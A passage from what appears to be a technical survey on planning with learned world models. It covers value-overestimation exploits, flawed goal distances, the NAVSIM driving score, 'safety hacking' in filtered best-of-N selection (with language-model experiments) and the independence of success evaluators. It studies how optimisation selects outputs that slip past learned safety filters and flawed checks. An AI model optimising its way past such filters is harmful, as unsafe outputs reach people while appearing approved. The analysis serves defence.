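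Evers and colleagues also change the score the planner uses while the robot is acting. They score the rollout at every length from one step to the full horizon, adding the value estimate at each stopping point, and average the results. In the five-step example, the overrated pose would appear in only one of five scores, so its error would count a fifth as much. Averaging helps less if the value function also overrates the states leading up to the pose. The complete system reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps, but it included several other changes.

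### Penalizing disagreement among value networks

*Beyond Policy Alignment* builds on the method of Lin and colleagues and adds a penalty to the planner's value term. The system has several value networks, which start from different random settings and usually disagree more about unfamiliar states. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of their estimates for the last predicted state. The planner then uses

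$$V_{\text{penalized}} = V - \eta(u)\,u,$$

where $\eta$ rises from near 0 to at most 0.5 as the disagreement grows relative to its recent average. At the average it is 0.25. The penalty affects only the ranking of candidate plans. The training targets for the value function stay the same, so the penalty influences training only through the actions the robot goes on to execute.

In the five-step example, lowering the value of the leaning pose by half a point would put plan A first. But if all the networks overestimate the pose's value by the same amount, their estimates match and the penalty doesn't change the order of the plans.

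The researchers tested the penalty by removing it from their complete system, which also includes two changes to training. The average return fell from 387 to 206 on a task where a humanoid balances on an unstable board, and from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task. The success rate fell from 19% to zero on both. However, each average comes from three training runs, and the complete system's returns had standard deviations of 255 and 200. Across 13 humanoid tasks, the complete system did better than the method of Lin and colleagues on eight and worse on five. The study didn't measure the accuracy of the value estimates, so it can't confirm that the penalty worked by steering the planner away from overrated states.

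*Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) proposes a similar remedy, giving the value function (or "critic") less weight where its networks disagree, because a planner "will immediately exploit critic mismatches."

Spieler and Behnke provide some evidence that disagreement is a useful warning of value errors. In a task where a simulated dog has to run, they compared the disagreement in each episode with the size of the value error and found a rank correlation of 0.68 with MPPI as the planner. This is far from perfect, and it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

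Their own penalty made TD-MPC2 worse when they added it to agents that had already finished training. The average return on eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Almost all of this drop came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the return fell from 5,037 to 399. Without that task, the average fell only from 150 to 133. The drop may have been so large there because the penalty multiplies the disagreement by the average value estimate. If all rewards are ten times as large, the penalty grows a hundredfold while the rest of the score grows tenfold, and rewards in the reaching task are much larger than in the others. *Beyond Policy Alignment* avoids this problem by comparing disagreement with its own recent average.

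### Small gaps and underestimates

Spieler and Behnke also report a case with little sign of exploitation, the Acrobot task, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright using a single motor. They compared predicted with actual returns in ten episodes for each of three training runs and found only small differences. They suggest that the prediction horizon was short enough and that replanning at every step helped compensate for errors.

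These two features can't be the whole explanation, because TD-MPC2 also replans at every step and has an even shorter horizon.

| | TD-MPC2 (Lin and colleagues) | Acrobot (Spieler and Behnke) | Running dog (Spieler and Behnke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 3 steps | 15 steps | 3 steps |
| Motor commands per step | 4 to 61 | 1 | 38 |
| Replanning | every step | every step | every step |
| Comparison | value at the start with the policy's return | predicted with actual return | value at the start with the policy's return |
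| Result | overestimates of 15% to 2,159% | small differences | overestimate, later underestimate |

The Acrobot planner has only one command to choose, so there are fewer errors to combine. It also searches much less than TD-MPC2, which samples 512 plans in each of at least six rounds. The Acrobot planner starts from five variations of the policy's plan and improves each with one gradient step, so its plans stay close to the policy's. It also averages value estimates from several points along the rollout, which makes it depend less on the last state. The comparison covers total returns and doesn't test the value function separately, and the agent averaged only 147 points on a task with a maximum of about 1,000. The small differences therefore don't show how accurate the value estimates would be for a more successful agent.

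Having many motor commands doesn't always lead to lasting overestimation. Spieler and Behnke used Lin and colleagues' method to measure TD-MPC2's value errors on the running dog, and found that it overestimated the values early in training and underestimated them by the end. The errors were also smaller than those Lin and colleagues had reported.

In a further test, a stronger policy from BMPC controlled the dog while other value functions predicted its returns. A value function trained without a planner predicted nearly the same low value for every episode, probably because its training data included no behaviour that earned high rewards. One trained with MPPI also underestimated the returns, but by less.

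Underestimates can also persist. A plan that leads to an underrated state gets a low score, so the planner rejects it and the robot never learns what the state is worth. MPPI's many random samples make the robot more likely to reach such states anyway. A planner that stays close to its policy is less able to exploit overestimates, but it is also less likely to find a better plan.

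## Objectives that favour unsafe or unfinished plans

A planner with accurate predictions and accurate learned estimates can still choose a bad plan if its score measures the wrong thing. Distance to a goal photograph is a common example. Planners measure this distance between learned representations because a pixel-by-pixel comparison depends mostly on whatever takes up most of the image, such as the robot's own arm. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) shows in experiments with LeWorldModel that nearby representations don't always correspond to nearby outcomes, even on a simple task.

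Walls are one reason an objective can favour a plan that doesn't reach the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) compares the goal image with images of a ball at every permitted position in its navigation tasks. The images were rendered, not predicted, so prediction errors played no part. The distance was often informative near the goal, but further away it could favour a similar-looking position on the other side of a wall.

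A planner can also undervalue detours. A route through a door may first lead away from the goal, and if the planning horizon ends before the route turns back, its first steps can score worse than steps that achieve nothing. A longer horizon would let the planner count the later progress towards the goal, but the planner would also have more action sequences to search, and prediction errors would have more time to build up.

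### A distance that stops growing

The usual test for these problems is TwoRoom, a simulated task in which an agent must reach a target in one of two rooms connected by a door. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The world model was accurate enough. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

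The problem was that the distance between representations did not reliably increase with distance in the arena. It averaged 15.9 for positions up to 20 units apart, 20.0 for positions 60 to 80 units apart and 20.7 for 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. An agent far from its goal could therefore lower its predicted cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started.

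*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) explains why the distance carries so little information. A linear formula can recover the agent's position from LeWorldModel's representation to within about 2 pixels. But the squared distance adds up differences in every direction of the representation, and the directions that encode position contribute less than 1% of the total. The rest mostly reflects features unrelated to reaching the goal.

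The agent succeeded in 90.8% of trials when Li and colleagues planned with only the part of the distance that encodes position, but in just 1.7% when they used either the remainder alone or the full distance. A much larger search, with 1,000 samples per round for 20 rounds, raised success with the full distance only to 2.5%.

### Counting steps to the goal

Both studies then replaced the distance with a small network that estimates how many steps apart two images are. They trained it on pairs of frames from the same recording, with the number of steps between them as the label, and left the world model and the search unchanged. In Li and colleagues' tests, this raised the success rate on a set of distant goals from 7.0% to 96.7%. With a network trained on shuffled labels, the success rate was zero.

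Singh also tried a simpler cost, which reads the agent's position out of the representation and measures the straight-line distance to the goal. The table compares the three costs on goals 100 steps away, with 50 trials each. The middle column shows the average cost between positions on opposite sides of the wall, divided by the average cost between equally distant positions in the same room.

| Predicted cost | Cost across the wall relative to the same room | Goals reached |
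|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between representations | 0.96 | 26% |
| Straight-line distance between positions | 1.00 | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 1.24 | 98% |

Most of the improvement comes from measuring position at all, and accounting for the wall adds a little more. Other results also suggest that the wall is not the main problem. Li and colleagues' original planner reached only 10% of distant goals in the same room, compared with 4% across the wall. With another world model, PLDM, it reached 61% across the wall but only 4% within a room. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a preregistered test of whether goals across the wall are harder than equally distant goals in the same room. The effect found with one trained model did not hold with another.

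The quality of the training recordings limits how accurate an estimate of the number of steps can be. When Li and colleagues trained the estimate on recordings with few trips through the doorway, the agent reached none of the goals. Balancing the recordings around the doorway raised the success rate to 100%. The estimate also failed when they rotated the wall. Because the label is the same in both directions, the estimate can't represent actions that are hard to undo, such as spilling a cup of water.

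With LeWorldModel's released weights, planning with the straight-line distance reached 70% of distant goals, while planning with the step estimate reached only 34%. Singh attributes this gap to training the estimate on real images when the planner uses it on predicted ones. This can't be the full explanation, because Singh also trained the version that reached 34% on predicted images, and its error on them was only 11% larger than on real ones. CEM may choose actions that lead to predicted states that the recorded actions never produce.

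Object-pushing tasks benefit less. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, Li and colleagues combined the original distance with a cost trained on the block's true state. This raised success from 40% to 53% on a harder version and from 16% to 22% on the hardest. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses a learned time-based cost for navigation and reaching, but keeps the ordinary distance for Push-T and for moving a cube.

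### Scoring a moment the robot never reaches

Replanning introduces another mismatch. A planner may score the state at the end of a ten-step plan, execute three steps, and then plan again. The robot never carries out the last seven steps, even though the score depended on them. Vesessook and Yang argue in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that researchers can then blame the world model for a fault in the scoring.

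Suppose a robot can reach its goal in five steps. One plan moves steadily for ten steps at half speed, and another waits for five steps and then moves at full speed. Both end at the goal, so they get the same score. If the planner picks the second plan and replans after three steps, the robot has not moved, and the same two plans are available again. The robot could wait forever even though every plan the planner picks reaches the goal.

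Vesessook and Yang scored the state at the moment of replanning instead, which fixed planning on Push-T and the ordinary version of TwoRoom. Adding up costs along the way fixed it on much of a broader set of tasks. Neither change was enough on a deceptive version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where planning with the best single-number objective they tried succeeded in 26.5% of trials. Scoring an earlier state probably makes detours look even worse, since the agent is then still moving away from the goal.

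When the researchers gave the agent intermediate targets (*waypoints*) and a local controller to reach them, success rose to between 78.8% and 92.7%. With a waypoint at the door, for example, the agent no longer has to accept a worse objective value to get there. However, simply retrieving the nearest recorded example was also competitive, so some of the gain may come from reusing recorded routes.

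Single-number objectives can do better than 26.5%. Planners using the step estimates of Li and colleagues and of Singh, which are also single numbers, reached over 96% of distant goals on other versions of TwoRoom. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports near-perfect success for most planners once they use a learned value function. The mismatch with replanning doesn't explain the failures in Li and colleagues' and Singh's tests, because their planners executed each plan to the end before planning again.

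### The NAVSIM driving score

Driving has several objectives at once, and the designers must decide how to combine them. Dauner and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, do this with a formula called the PDM score. *ReactDrive* (2026) gives it with the benchmark's default weights:

$$\text{PDM score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1:

- $NC$ drops when the car causes a collision.
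- $DAC$ drops when the car leaves the drivable area.
- $TTC$ is the time margin. It is 1 unless, at some point in the next four seconds, the car would hit something within a set time if it kept its speed and direction, in which case it is 0.
- $EP$ is the car's progress along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- $C$ is comfort, which requires acceleration and jerk to stay within limits.

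*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls $NC$ and $DAC$ *penalty gates* because a violation can set the whole score to zero. The other three terms form a weighted average.

*DA-WAM* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for human drivers that can be used to check the weights. On a scale of 0 to 100, human drivers get 100 for both gates and for the time margin, 87.5 for progress and 99.9 for comfort. The formula gives (500 + 437.5 + 199.8)/12 = 94.8, which matches the listed total. Nearly all of the missing 5.2 points come from progress, so a planner can score noticeably higher than the human drivers only by covering more distance than they did.

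A planner can use the same formula to rank candidates by their predicted futures. The following invented plans all stay within the drivable area.

| Candidate plan | $NC$ | $TTC$ | $EP$ | $C$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Drives fast with no time margin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Drives at a moderate speed | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Crashes, as the model predicts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
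| Crashes, but the model predicts no crash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1.00** |

When the world model's predictions are accurate, the planner picks the moderate driver. But many driving models fail to predict crashes, and a plan that leads to an unpredicted crash receives the full score.

The parked car scores the same as the car with no time margin, because the progress and time-margin terms have equal weight. If the world model wrongly predicts that every moving plan loses its time margin, no moving plan can score above 0.58, and the car may stay where it is. The benchmark would then deduct the full 5/12 for progress. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so they may drive into it, but the benchmark might not penalize these collisions. Dauner and colleagues ignore some collisions that happen while the car is stationary because they don't consider it at fault.

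The newer version of the benchmark gives a higher score for standing still. According to *Vault* (2026), the average now includes lane keeping and two measures of smooth driving, each with a weight of 2. A parked car can satisfy all three, so its score rises from 7/12 to 11/16, or 0.69. The new version also removes some penalties when the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This makes sense if the human had to cross a line to pass an obstacle, but a planner that breaks the rule for no good reason also avoids the penalty.

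The time margin is scored as pass or fail, so a plan gains nothing by exceeding the threshold by more than a little. A plan that stays just above the threshold and makes full progress scores 1.00, while a plan with a generous margin and 90% progress scores 0.96. If the world model slightly overestimates the gap to the next car, the first plan's actual score is 0.58. The planner therefore prefers the plan whose score is more sensitive to a small prediction error.

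### Gates compared with sums

Multiplying by a gate matters most when every safe plan scores poorly on the other terms. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. Braking hard avoids a collision, but the car loses its time margin, the braking is uncomfortable, and progress is only 0.2. The NAVSIM formula gives this plan a score of 1/12, or about 0.08, and gives hitting the pedestrian a score of 0.

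Now suppose the designers add $NC$ to the average with a weight of 5 instead of multiplying by it. Braking then scores (5 + 1)/17 = 0.35, and hitting the pedestrian scores (5 + 2)/17 = 0.41, because driving on is comfortable and makes full progress. The planner would choose to hit the pedestrian even though it predicts the collision.

A larger weight on the collision term fixes this. A plan with a predicted collision can earn at most 7 points for progress and comfort, so any weight above 7 ranks every collision-free plan first. But the required weight grows whenever designers add another term. With the three extra terms in the newer NAVSIM score, it would have to exceed 11. A gate that sets the whole score to zero when a collision is predicted doesn't need to be adjusted as terms are added.

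Gates that drop to zero also create ties. If every candidate crashes, they all score zero, and the planner cannot rank a slow crash above a fast one. Softer gates avoid these ties. NAVSIM's penalty for hitting a static object is milder, according to *MORE* (2026), and the gate in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* penalizes early collisions more than late ones. But a soft gate again lets the planner trade away safety. If the gate only halves the score, a comfortable crash at full progress gets 0.29, more than the 0.08 for hard braking.

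Designers also decide how much progress a planner should give up for safety. Zhong and colleagues trained a network to score candidate driving plans, then trained it further on plans that resembled the human driver's but were less safe. The average total score rose from 93.46 to 93.68, although progress fell by 0.50 points. Progress has a weight of 5/12, so its fall lowered the total by about 0.21 points, and the other terms must have added about 0.43. With different weights, the same change in driving could have lowered the total.

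### Safety filters followed by reward ranking

A gate calculated from predictions works like a safety filter. It rejects plans with a predicted violation, and the planner ranks the rest by the other terms. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this combination of filtering and ranking for learned filters and rewards. The procedure it studies draws $N$ candidates independently, rejects those that the learned safety model classifies as unsafe, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest learned reward. *Safety hacking* occurs when the returned candidate passes the filter but is unsafe.

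This takes two steps. First, some unsafe candidates pass the filter, which the researchers call *contamination*. The ranking may then select these candidates more often than their share of the pool would predict, which is *amplification*. Without amplification, adding candidates does not make an unsafe selection more likely. If 1% of the candidates that pass are unsafe and their rewards follow the same distribution as those of the safe ones, the chance of selecting an unsafe candidate stays at 1% however large $N$ is.

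For any reward threshold $t$, let $A(t)$ be the probability that a random candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. Let $B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe candidate. If at least one unsafe candidate scores above $t$ and no safe one does, the procedure must return an unsafe candidate. The chance of safety hacking is therefore at least

$$(1-A(t))^N - (1-A(t)-B(t))^N.$$

The first term is the probability that no safe candidate scores above $t$, and the second removes the cases where no unsafe candidate does either.

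Suppose 1% of all candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe candidate. Let $t$ be the highest reward a safe candidate can get. Then $A(t) = 0$, $B(t) = 0.01$, and the bound becomes $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 1% for one candidate, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. The undetected crash in the driving example follows this pattern if no safe candidate can get the maximum reward.

If the unsafe candidates that pass a safety filter still have the highest rewards, a better filter only increases the number of candidates the planner can consider before it is likely to choose an unsafe one. When 0.1% of the remaining candidates are unsafe instead of 1%, considering ten times as many produces about the same risk. The safety model and the reward model can both have tiny average errors, because such rare candidates barely affect the averages.

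### The tail condition

The unsafe candidates don't have to outscore every safe one. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as $N$ grows if there are thresholds $t_N$ for which

$$N A(t_N) \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad N B(t_N) \to \infty.$$

The expected number of safe candidates above the threshold is $N A(t_N)$, and the expected number of unsafe ones is $N B(t_N)$. As the pool grows, the top of the ranking then contains only unsafe candidates.

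As in the earlier example of safe and unsafe routes past a person, unequal bell-curve errors are enough to cause this, provided that true rewards have limits. Let the reward model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_A$ for safe candidates and a larger one, $\sigma_B$, for unsafe candidates that pass the filter. The chance that an error exceeds $c\sqrt{\ln N}$ is roughly $N^{-c^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, so the expected number of such errors among $N$ candidates grows or shrinks like

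$$N^{\,1-c^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

If $c$ lies between $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_A$ and $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_B$, the exponent is negative for safe candidates and positive for unsafe ones.

Wachi and colleagues simulated such a case. In their simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the reward errors were five times as large for the unsafe candidates as for the safe ones. The procedure returned an unsafe result 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192.

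### Experiments with language models

Wachi and colleagues tested their theory on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and the reward model Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which can also be wrong, judged which answers were unsafe.

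Safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256. At 256 answers, only 1.6% of cases had no safe answer that passed the filter. In another 11.7%, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward.

The researchers then ranked the same filtered answers with a different reward model, Skywork. Safety hacking now fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as the number of answers increased. Cases without a safe answer stayed at 1.6%, while cases in which an unsafe answer won dropped to 5.3%. The filter and the answers were the same, so the reward model's ranking determined whether searching more made the outcome safer or less safe.

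Even with Beaver, the increase was 4.3 percentage points, far from the near certainty in the simulation. The theorem describes what happens as $N$ grows without limit, and 256 answers may be too few to show it. Most real reward models may also not satisfy the theorem's tail condition. But Skywork's good result doesn't guarantee that it would remain safe with many more answers.

### What coverage control can do

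*Coverage control* limits how far the final choice may depart from a random choice among the candidates that passed the filter. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of those candidates. For each candidate, let $w$ be the probability that the final procedure returns it, divided by its probability under a random choice. Under a random choice, $w$ has mean 1 and variance $C - 1$, where $C$ is the *coverage coefficient*. If the final procedure itself chooses at random, $C = 1$.

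The difference between the final risk and $\kappa$ is the covariance between $w$ and being unsafe. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

$$\lvert P(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa \rvert \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa = 1\%$ and $C = 2$, the risk is at most about 11%, however many candidates the procedure draws. Ordinary best-of-$N$ has no such limit because $C$ grows with $N$. If 256 candidates pass the filter and the procedure always takes the top one, $C$ is about 128 and the bound exceeds 100%.

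Wachi and colleagues propose a method that keeps $C$ small. It first clips the rewards to a fixed range, so that no candidate can have an extreme score. It then gives each remaining candidate the weight

$$\max\left(0, \frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and draws one at random according to these weights. Here $r$ is the clipped reward, $\lambda$ is a cutoff chosen so that the weights average 1, and $\beta$ controls how cautiously the method follows the rewards. $C$ is then at most $1 + R/\beta$, where $R$ is the width of the reward range. For a range of 4 points and $\beta = 1$, $C$ is at most 5, and a 1% contamination can grow to at most about 21%. A larger $\beta$ tightens the limit but makes less use of the rewards.

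Coverage control can't remove unsafe candidates that passed the filter. Even a random choice returns one with probability $\kappa$. Coverage control can also raise the unsafe rate when the reward model gives safe candidates higher rewards. With Skywork and 256 answers, it returned unsafe answers in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest-reward answer. With Beaver, its unsafe rate stayed closer to that of a random choice than the rate for taking the highest-reward answer did.

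### Independent samples and CEM

The theorems also cover plans for robots and cars, provided that a fixed procedure draws the candidates independently. *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that comes close to this setting. The planner generates several trajectories from separate random starts and picks the one that a learned value function scores highest. That function was trained on a score similar to NAVSIM's. The planner has no separate safety filter, so the value function must both detect unsafe plans and rank the safe ones.

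CEM doesn't satisfy the assumption, because it draws each new round of plans from around the best-scored plans of the last. If some of those were unsafe and had passed the filter, the next round would contain more like them. The contamination could then grow during the search, while the theorems treat it as fixed. Wachi and colleagues expect that adaptive searches may amplify filter errors more than independent sampling does, but they haven't proved or measured this.

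## What makes a success evaluator independent

The safety filter and the reward model had already approved the selected answers, so Wachi and colleagues needed a separate classifier to count the unsafe ones. Similarly, a planner's score can't show whether the chosen plan works, because the planner chose that plan for having the best score.

On the Metaworld robot-arm tasks, Jia and colleagues compared the plans CEM chose with action sequences known to solve the tasks. The world model predicted a cost of about 0.32 for CEM's plans and 0.58 for the known solutions, although the real cost of a known solution is zero. Across executed plans, the predicted cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. When the researchers computed the same cost from the image the simulator actually reached, the AUROC rose to 0.94.

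Replacing the predicted image with a real one therefore made the cost informative on these tasks. The recomputed cost still isn't an independent evaluator, because it uses the planner's own encoder and goal photograph. In the example of the robot carrying a cup, the goal photograph includes the gripper, so the plan that stops just short matches it best. A real photograph of that ending would get the same good score.

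### Conditions for independence

An evaluator is independent of a planner when the planner's preferences don't make the evaluator's mistakes more likely. An independent evaluator can still make mistakes. If it passes a random tenth of all failures, the planner gains nothing by searching for plans that fool it. A more accurate evaluator can be less trustworthy if the few failures it passes are the ones the planner tends to choose.

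One way to make an evaluator independent is to give it information that the score lacks. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that checked its own success using only readings from its joints. For each of two tasks, Bedi collected 500 attempts that passed this check and looked up the object's real position in the simulator. By that measure, 47.6% of the cube handovers and 31.8% of the peg insertions had failed.

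Bedi then trained detectors to find these false successes. For the peg, a detector that used joint speeds found 65% of them, while one that used the peg's position and size in a camera image found 94%. For the cube, both found at least 97%, because the failures changed the load on the arm. Bedi warns that the figures for joint data are too optimistic, because the simulator had no sensor noise and the speeds that revealed false successes differed from those in real ones by about one part in a thousand.

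An evaluator that works from predicted images has no new information about the real outcome. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes two such systems: GE-Sim 2.0, in which a learned judge rates generated videos, and RISE, in which one part of the world model predicts futures and another rates them. If the world model is failure-insensitive, like several that Xu and colleagues tested, the judge cannot detect a missed grasp that the video shows as a success.

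The evaluator should also have different training data and a different encoder from the reward model. Robometer and RoboReward come from different research groups, but both start from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and were trained on the Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena recordings. On the drawer task, training with either one increased wrong-object failures by about 11 points. An engineer who trained with one and checked the result with the other could have missed the problem. The shared origins may not be the cause, since Luo and colleagues note that vision-language models in general have trouble with spatial references and with telling objects apart by colour.

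The planner should not use the evaluator's verdicts to choose what to execute, and its designers should not use them to decide what to change. The designers should also fix the success criterion before they see any results, so that they can't pick a threshold that favours their method. Jia and colleagues wrote down their protocols before the runs and disclosed the one exception, part of an experiment that started 34 minutes before its protocol was written down. Luo and colleagues instead varied their threshold for counting the wrong drawer as open, and found the same effect at every value from 5 to 40 millimetres.

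### How the criterion changes the verdict

On the block-pushing task Push-T, Jia and colleagues count *object success* when the block ends close to its target position and angle, and *full success* when the pusher also ends close to its own target. They compared ordinary CEM with a version that samples only plans ending with the pusher in the right place. With DINO-WM as the world model, the results on 96 episodes were:

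| Planner | Object success | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CEM | **79** | 62 |
| CEM with the pusher's end position fixed | 75 | **75** |

Ordinary CEM is better by one criterion and clearly worse by the other. Full success requires the position errors of the block and the pusher, combined into one distance, to stay below 20 units. If each is 15 units off, the combined error is $\sqrt{15^2+15^2} \approx 21$, and the attempt fails.

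Other common tasks have no condition on the arm. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) lists a criterion for moving a cube that requires only that the cube be within 4 centimetres of its target. The timing of the check also matters. In *AnyGoal* (2026), an episode succeeds if it meets the criterion at least once within 50 steps, so a block that slides through the target passes, even though it would fail a check of its final position.

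Partial credit can hide a complete lack of successes. A robot that always opens a drawer halfway scores 50% if the evaluator averages progress and 0% if it counts only completed tasks. When Liang and colleagues test failure detectors, they treat attempts with partial progress as failures.

Safe completion is an even stricter criterion, because it requires success without opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues measured how often the robot opened the wrong drawer in any attempt, including successful ones. After training with Robometer, this rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 10.9. The other 4.8 points must come from successful attempts in which the robot opened both drawers. Overall success rose by 10.2 points, so safe completion rose by only 5.4. The same calculation gives a rise of 10.5 points after training with true completion. True completion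 was ahead by 3.7 points on ordinary success, but its gain in safe completion was nearly twice as large as Robometer's.

### Costs and typical errors

| Evaluator | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the simulator's state | Low per attempt, once someone has built the simulation | Ignores whatever the criterion leaves out, and simulated physics may differ from reality |
| Physical trials with human labels | Robot time, supervision, wear and possible damage | Too few trials, and labels that other labels influence |
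| Learned success detector | One network run per video | Passes failures that look like successes |
| Panel of judge models | Several model runs per attempt | The judges make the same mistakes, or follow the same incomplete criteria |

Physical trials are the only evaluation in the table that includes real physics. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) notes that they are slow and wear out the robot, that mistakes can cause irreversible damage, and that few laboratories have enough robots to run many trials at once. Small samples also limit what the trials can show. In Luo and colleagues' tests on a real arm, with 120 trials per condition, training with true completion gave a success rate 2.5 points higher than training with Robometer, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 7.5 points lower to 13.3 points higher. Halving such an interval takes about four times as many trials.

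People also make mistakes when they label outcomes, and most measurements of these mistakes come from work on software agents that use websites. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators agreed on 195 of 200 recorded attempts. But in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts that people had labeled as successes in AgentRewardBench and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the task asked for a picture of a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose a screenshot from a phone.

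Human labels stop being independent when the annotators can see an automatic verdict. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), reviewers saw the automatic labels for 90 recordings of software agents, and for 67 recordings the reviewer confirmed all the labels in a single step. The study also used two annotators who saw no labels, and their labels are a better test of the automatic ones.

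### The arithmetic of an imperfect evaluator

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $d$ the share of successes that the evaluator passes, and $f$ its *false-pass rate*, the share of failures that it passes. The evaluator then reports a success rate of

$$p\,d + (1-p)\,f.$$

If 40% of attempts succeed, an evaluator that passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures reports a success rate of 36% + 6% = 42%. This is close to the true rate because the false passes roughly offset the missed successes, but one in seven of the passed attempts is a failure. That share differs from the false-pass rate, which is the share of failed attempts that pass. Bedi's 47.6% is the share of passed attempts that had failed.

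Liang and colleagues measured these rates for several learned detectors on 100 recordings of a real robot arm attempting seven tasks. The recordings, 30 successes and 70 failures, came from scenes that weren't in Robometer's training data. The detectors included VLAC, a network that generates robot actions and estimates progress. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the measured rates, averaged over tasks. The last column applies the formula to a robot that actually succeeds 40% of the time.

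| Detector | Successes passed | Failures passed | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 70% | 23% | 42% |
| RoboReward-4B | 63% | 31% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 80% | 88% |
| VLAC | 10% | 5% | 7% |

Robometer's estimated success rate would be almost right, but a third of the attempts it passed would be failures. VLAC passes the fewest failures because it rejects nearly everything. Rejecting every attempt would be correct 70% of the time on these recordings. For unbalanced tests, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes passed and the share of failures caught. This average is 73.5% for Robometer and 52.5% for VLAC, compared with 50% for guessing.

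Liang and colleagues rank the detectors by F1, a score that combines missed failures and false alarms. Their F1 scores are hard to interpret, because one method scores 0.48 despite catching no failures, which would give zero under the usual definition. The averages also hide differences between tasks. Robometer caught every failed attempt to move a banana but only 54% of the failed attempts to fold a towel, and it passed only 56% of the successful folds. These figures are rough because there were only about 14 recordings per task.

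Repeating a check doesn't necessarily help. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studies robots that move on to the next command when a detector reports that the last one is complete. The researchers made the detector wrong in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Errors did no harm at 10%, but at higher rates false passes drastically reduced performance because the robot moved on too early. Missed successes did less damage because a later check usually detected them. The researchers note that their artificial errors were independent from one check to the next, whereas a real detector may repeat the same mistake many times in a row.

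### Why selection raises the false-pass rate

Engineers usually measure a detector's error rates on attempts that no planner selected. Suppose an evaluator passes every cup that hovers just above its mark and catches every other kind of failure. If one in ten failures in those attempts is a hovering cup, the measured false-pass rate is 10%. Now suppose the planner's score also counts hovering cups as delivered. The planner will favor plans that leave the cup hovering, and these might make up half of the failures it executes. With the same 40% true success and 90% detection, the evaluator now reports a success rate of 36% + 30% = 66%.

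The general rule has the same form as the one for coverage control. Among the failing plans, let $e$ be 1 if the evaluator passes the plan and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w$ be how many times as often the planner selects the plan as a random choice among the failures would. The false-pass rate for the selected failures is then

$$f_{\text{selected}} = f + \mathrm{Cov}(w, e).$$

In the example, the planner selects hovering cups five times as often as a random choice would, and the covariance is 0.4. A scale under the mark would distinguish a hovering cup from a standing one. It might still pass 10% of failures because of a fault in its electronics, but the planner's score is unrelated to that fault. The covariance would therefore be zero, and the scale would pass 10% of failures however long the planner searched.

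An engineer who knows $d$ and $f$ can recover the true success rate by solving the first formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{d - f}.$$

For a reported rate of 42%, this correction gives 32/80, or 40%, which is the true rate. But if selection has raised the false-pass rate to 50% and the engineer still uses 10%, the reported 66% becomes 56/80, or 70%, which is even further from the true rate. The engineer has to measure the false-pass rate on plans that the planner selected, for example by having people label a sample of them. Without such a sample, the reported rate can rise while the true rate falls. If the true success rate fell from 40% to 30% while the false-pass rate rose from 10% to 50%, the reported rate would rise from 42% to 62%.

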